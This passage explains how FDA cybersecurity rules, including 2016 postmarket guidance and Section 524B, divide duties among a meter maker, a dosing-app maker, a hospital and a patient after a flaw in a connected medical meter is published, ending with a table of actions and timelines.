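The meter's manufacturer has the clearest duties. Its required plan should already cover how it learns of published flaws and responds to them. If a flaw could cause an uncontrolled risk, the manufacturer must make an update available as soon as possible. The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use sets targets of telling customers within 30 days of learning of such a flaw and distributing a fix within 60.

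These targets aren't legal deadlines, but the FDA offers an incentive to meet them. A manufacturer normally doesn't have to report the correction to the agency if it meets the targets, belongs to an organisation for sharing security information, and there are no known deaths or serious injuries. Otherwise, a manufacturer that corrects a product to reduce a health risk generally has 10 working days to report it.

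The app's manufacturer may not hear about the flaw at once, because the meter isn't in the app's SBOM. The FDA says a company's disclosure procedures may include informing users, customers, patients and "other relevant healthcare parties". That could include the maker of a connected app, but the wording doesn't require it.

If the app's manufacturer finds the CVE record on 15 March, its own 30 days would run until 14 April. Users could then wait more than six weeks after publication for a warning from the company whose app recommends their doses. The meter's manufacturer might warn them sooner if it has their contact details, but it may not know that they use the app, and it may not explain how a false reading could affect a dose.

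Once the app's manufacturer learns of the flaw, it should update its threat model and decide whether the flaw creates an uncontrolled risk in its own product. The same flaw could be minor for a patient who only looks at the readings but dangerous for one whose app uses them to calculate insulin doses. The manufacturer can't patch the meter, but if the risk is uncontrolled, it can change the app to require a result from a different meter before recommending a dose. Section 524B probably requires an update of this kind, although this is open to dispute because the meaning of "related systems" is uncertain.

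| Party | What it should do about the flaw | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Meter's manufacturer | Tell users and provide a fix | As soon as possible by law if the risk is uncontrolled, with FDA targets of 30 and 60 days after it learns |
| App's manufacturer | Reassess its own risk, warn users and change the app if needed | The same targets if the app's own risk is uncontrolled, counted from when it learns |
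| Hospital that uses the meter | Reassess the risk to patient data and follow the manufacturer's advice | No fixed period for an unexploited flaw under the traditional HIPAA rule |
| Patient | Follow the warning and install the update | No legal deadline |

Section 524B may not apply to the meter if the FDA authorised it before March 2023. The FDA could still act against an unsafe product under its general powers, but the meter's manufacturer might have no update system and no plan to build one. The app's manufacturer would then have to decide whether to keep accepting readings from a meter that nobody was going to fix.
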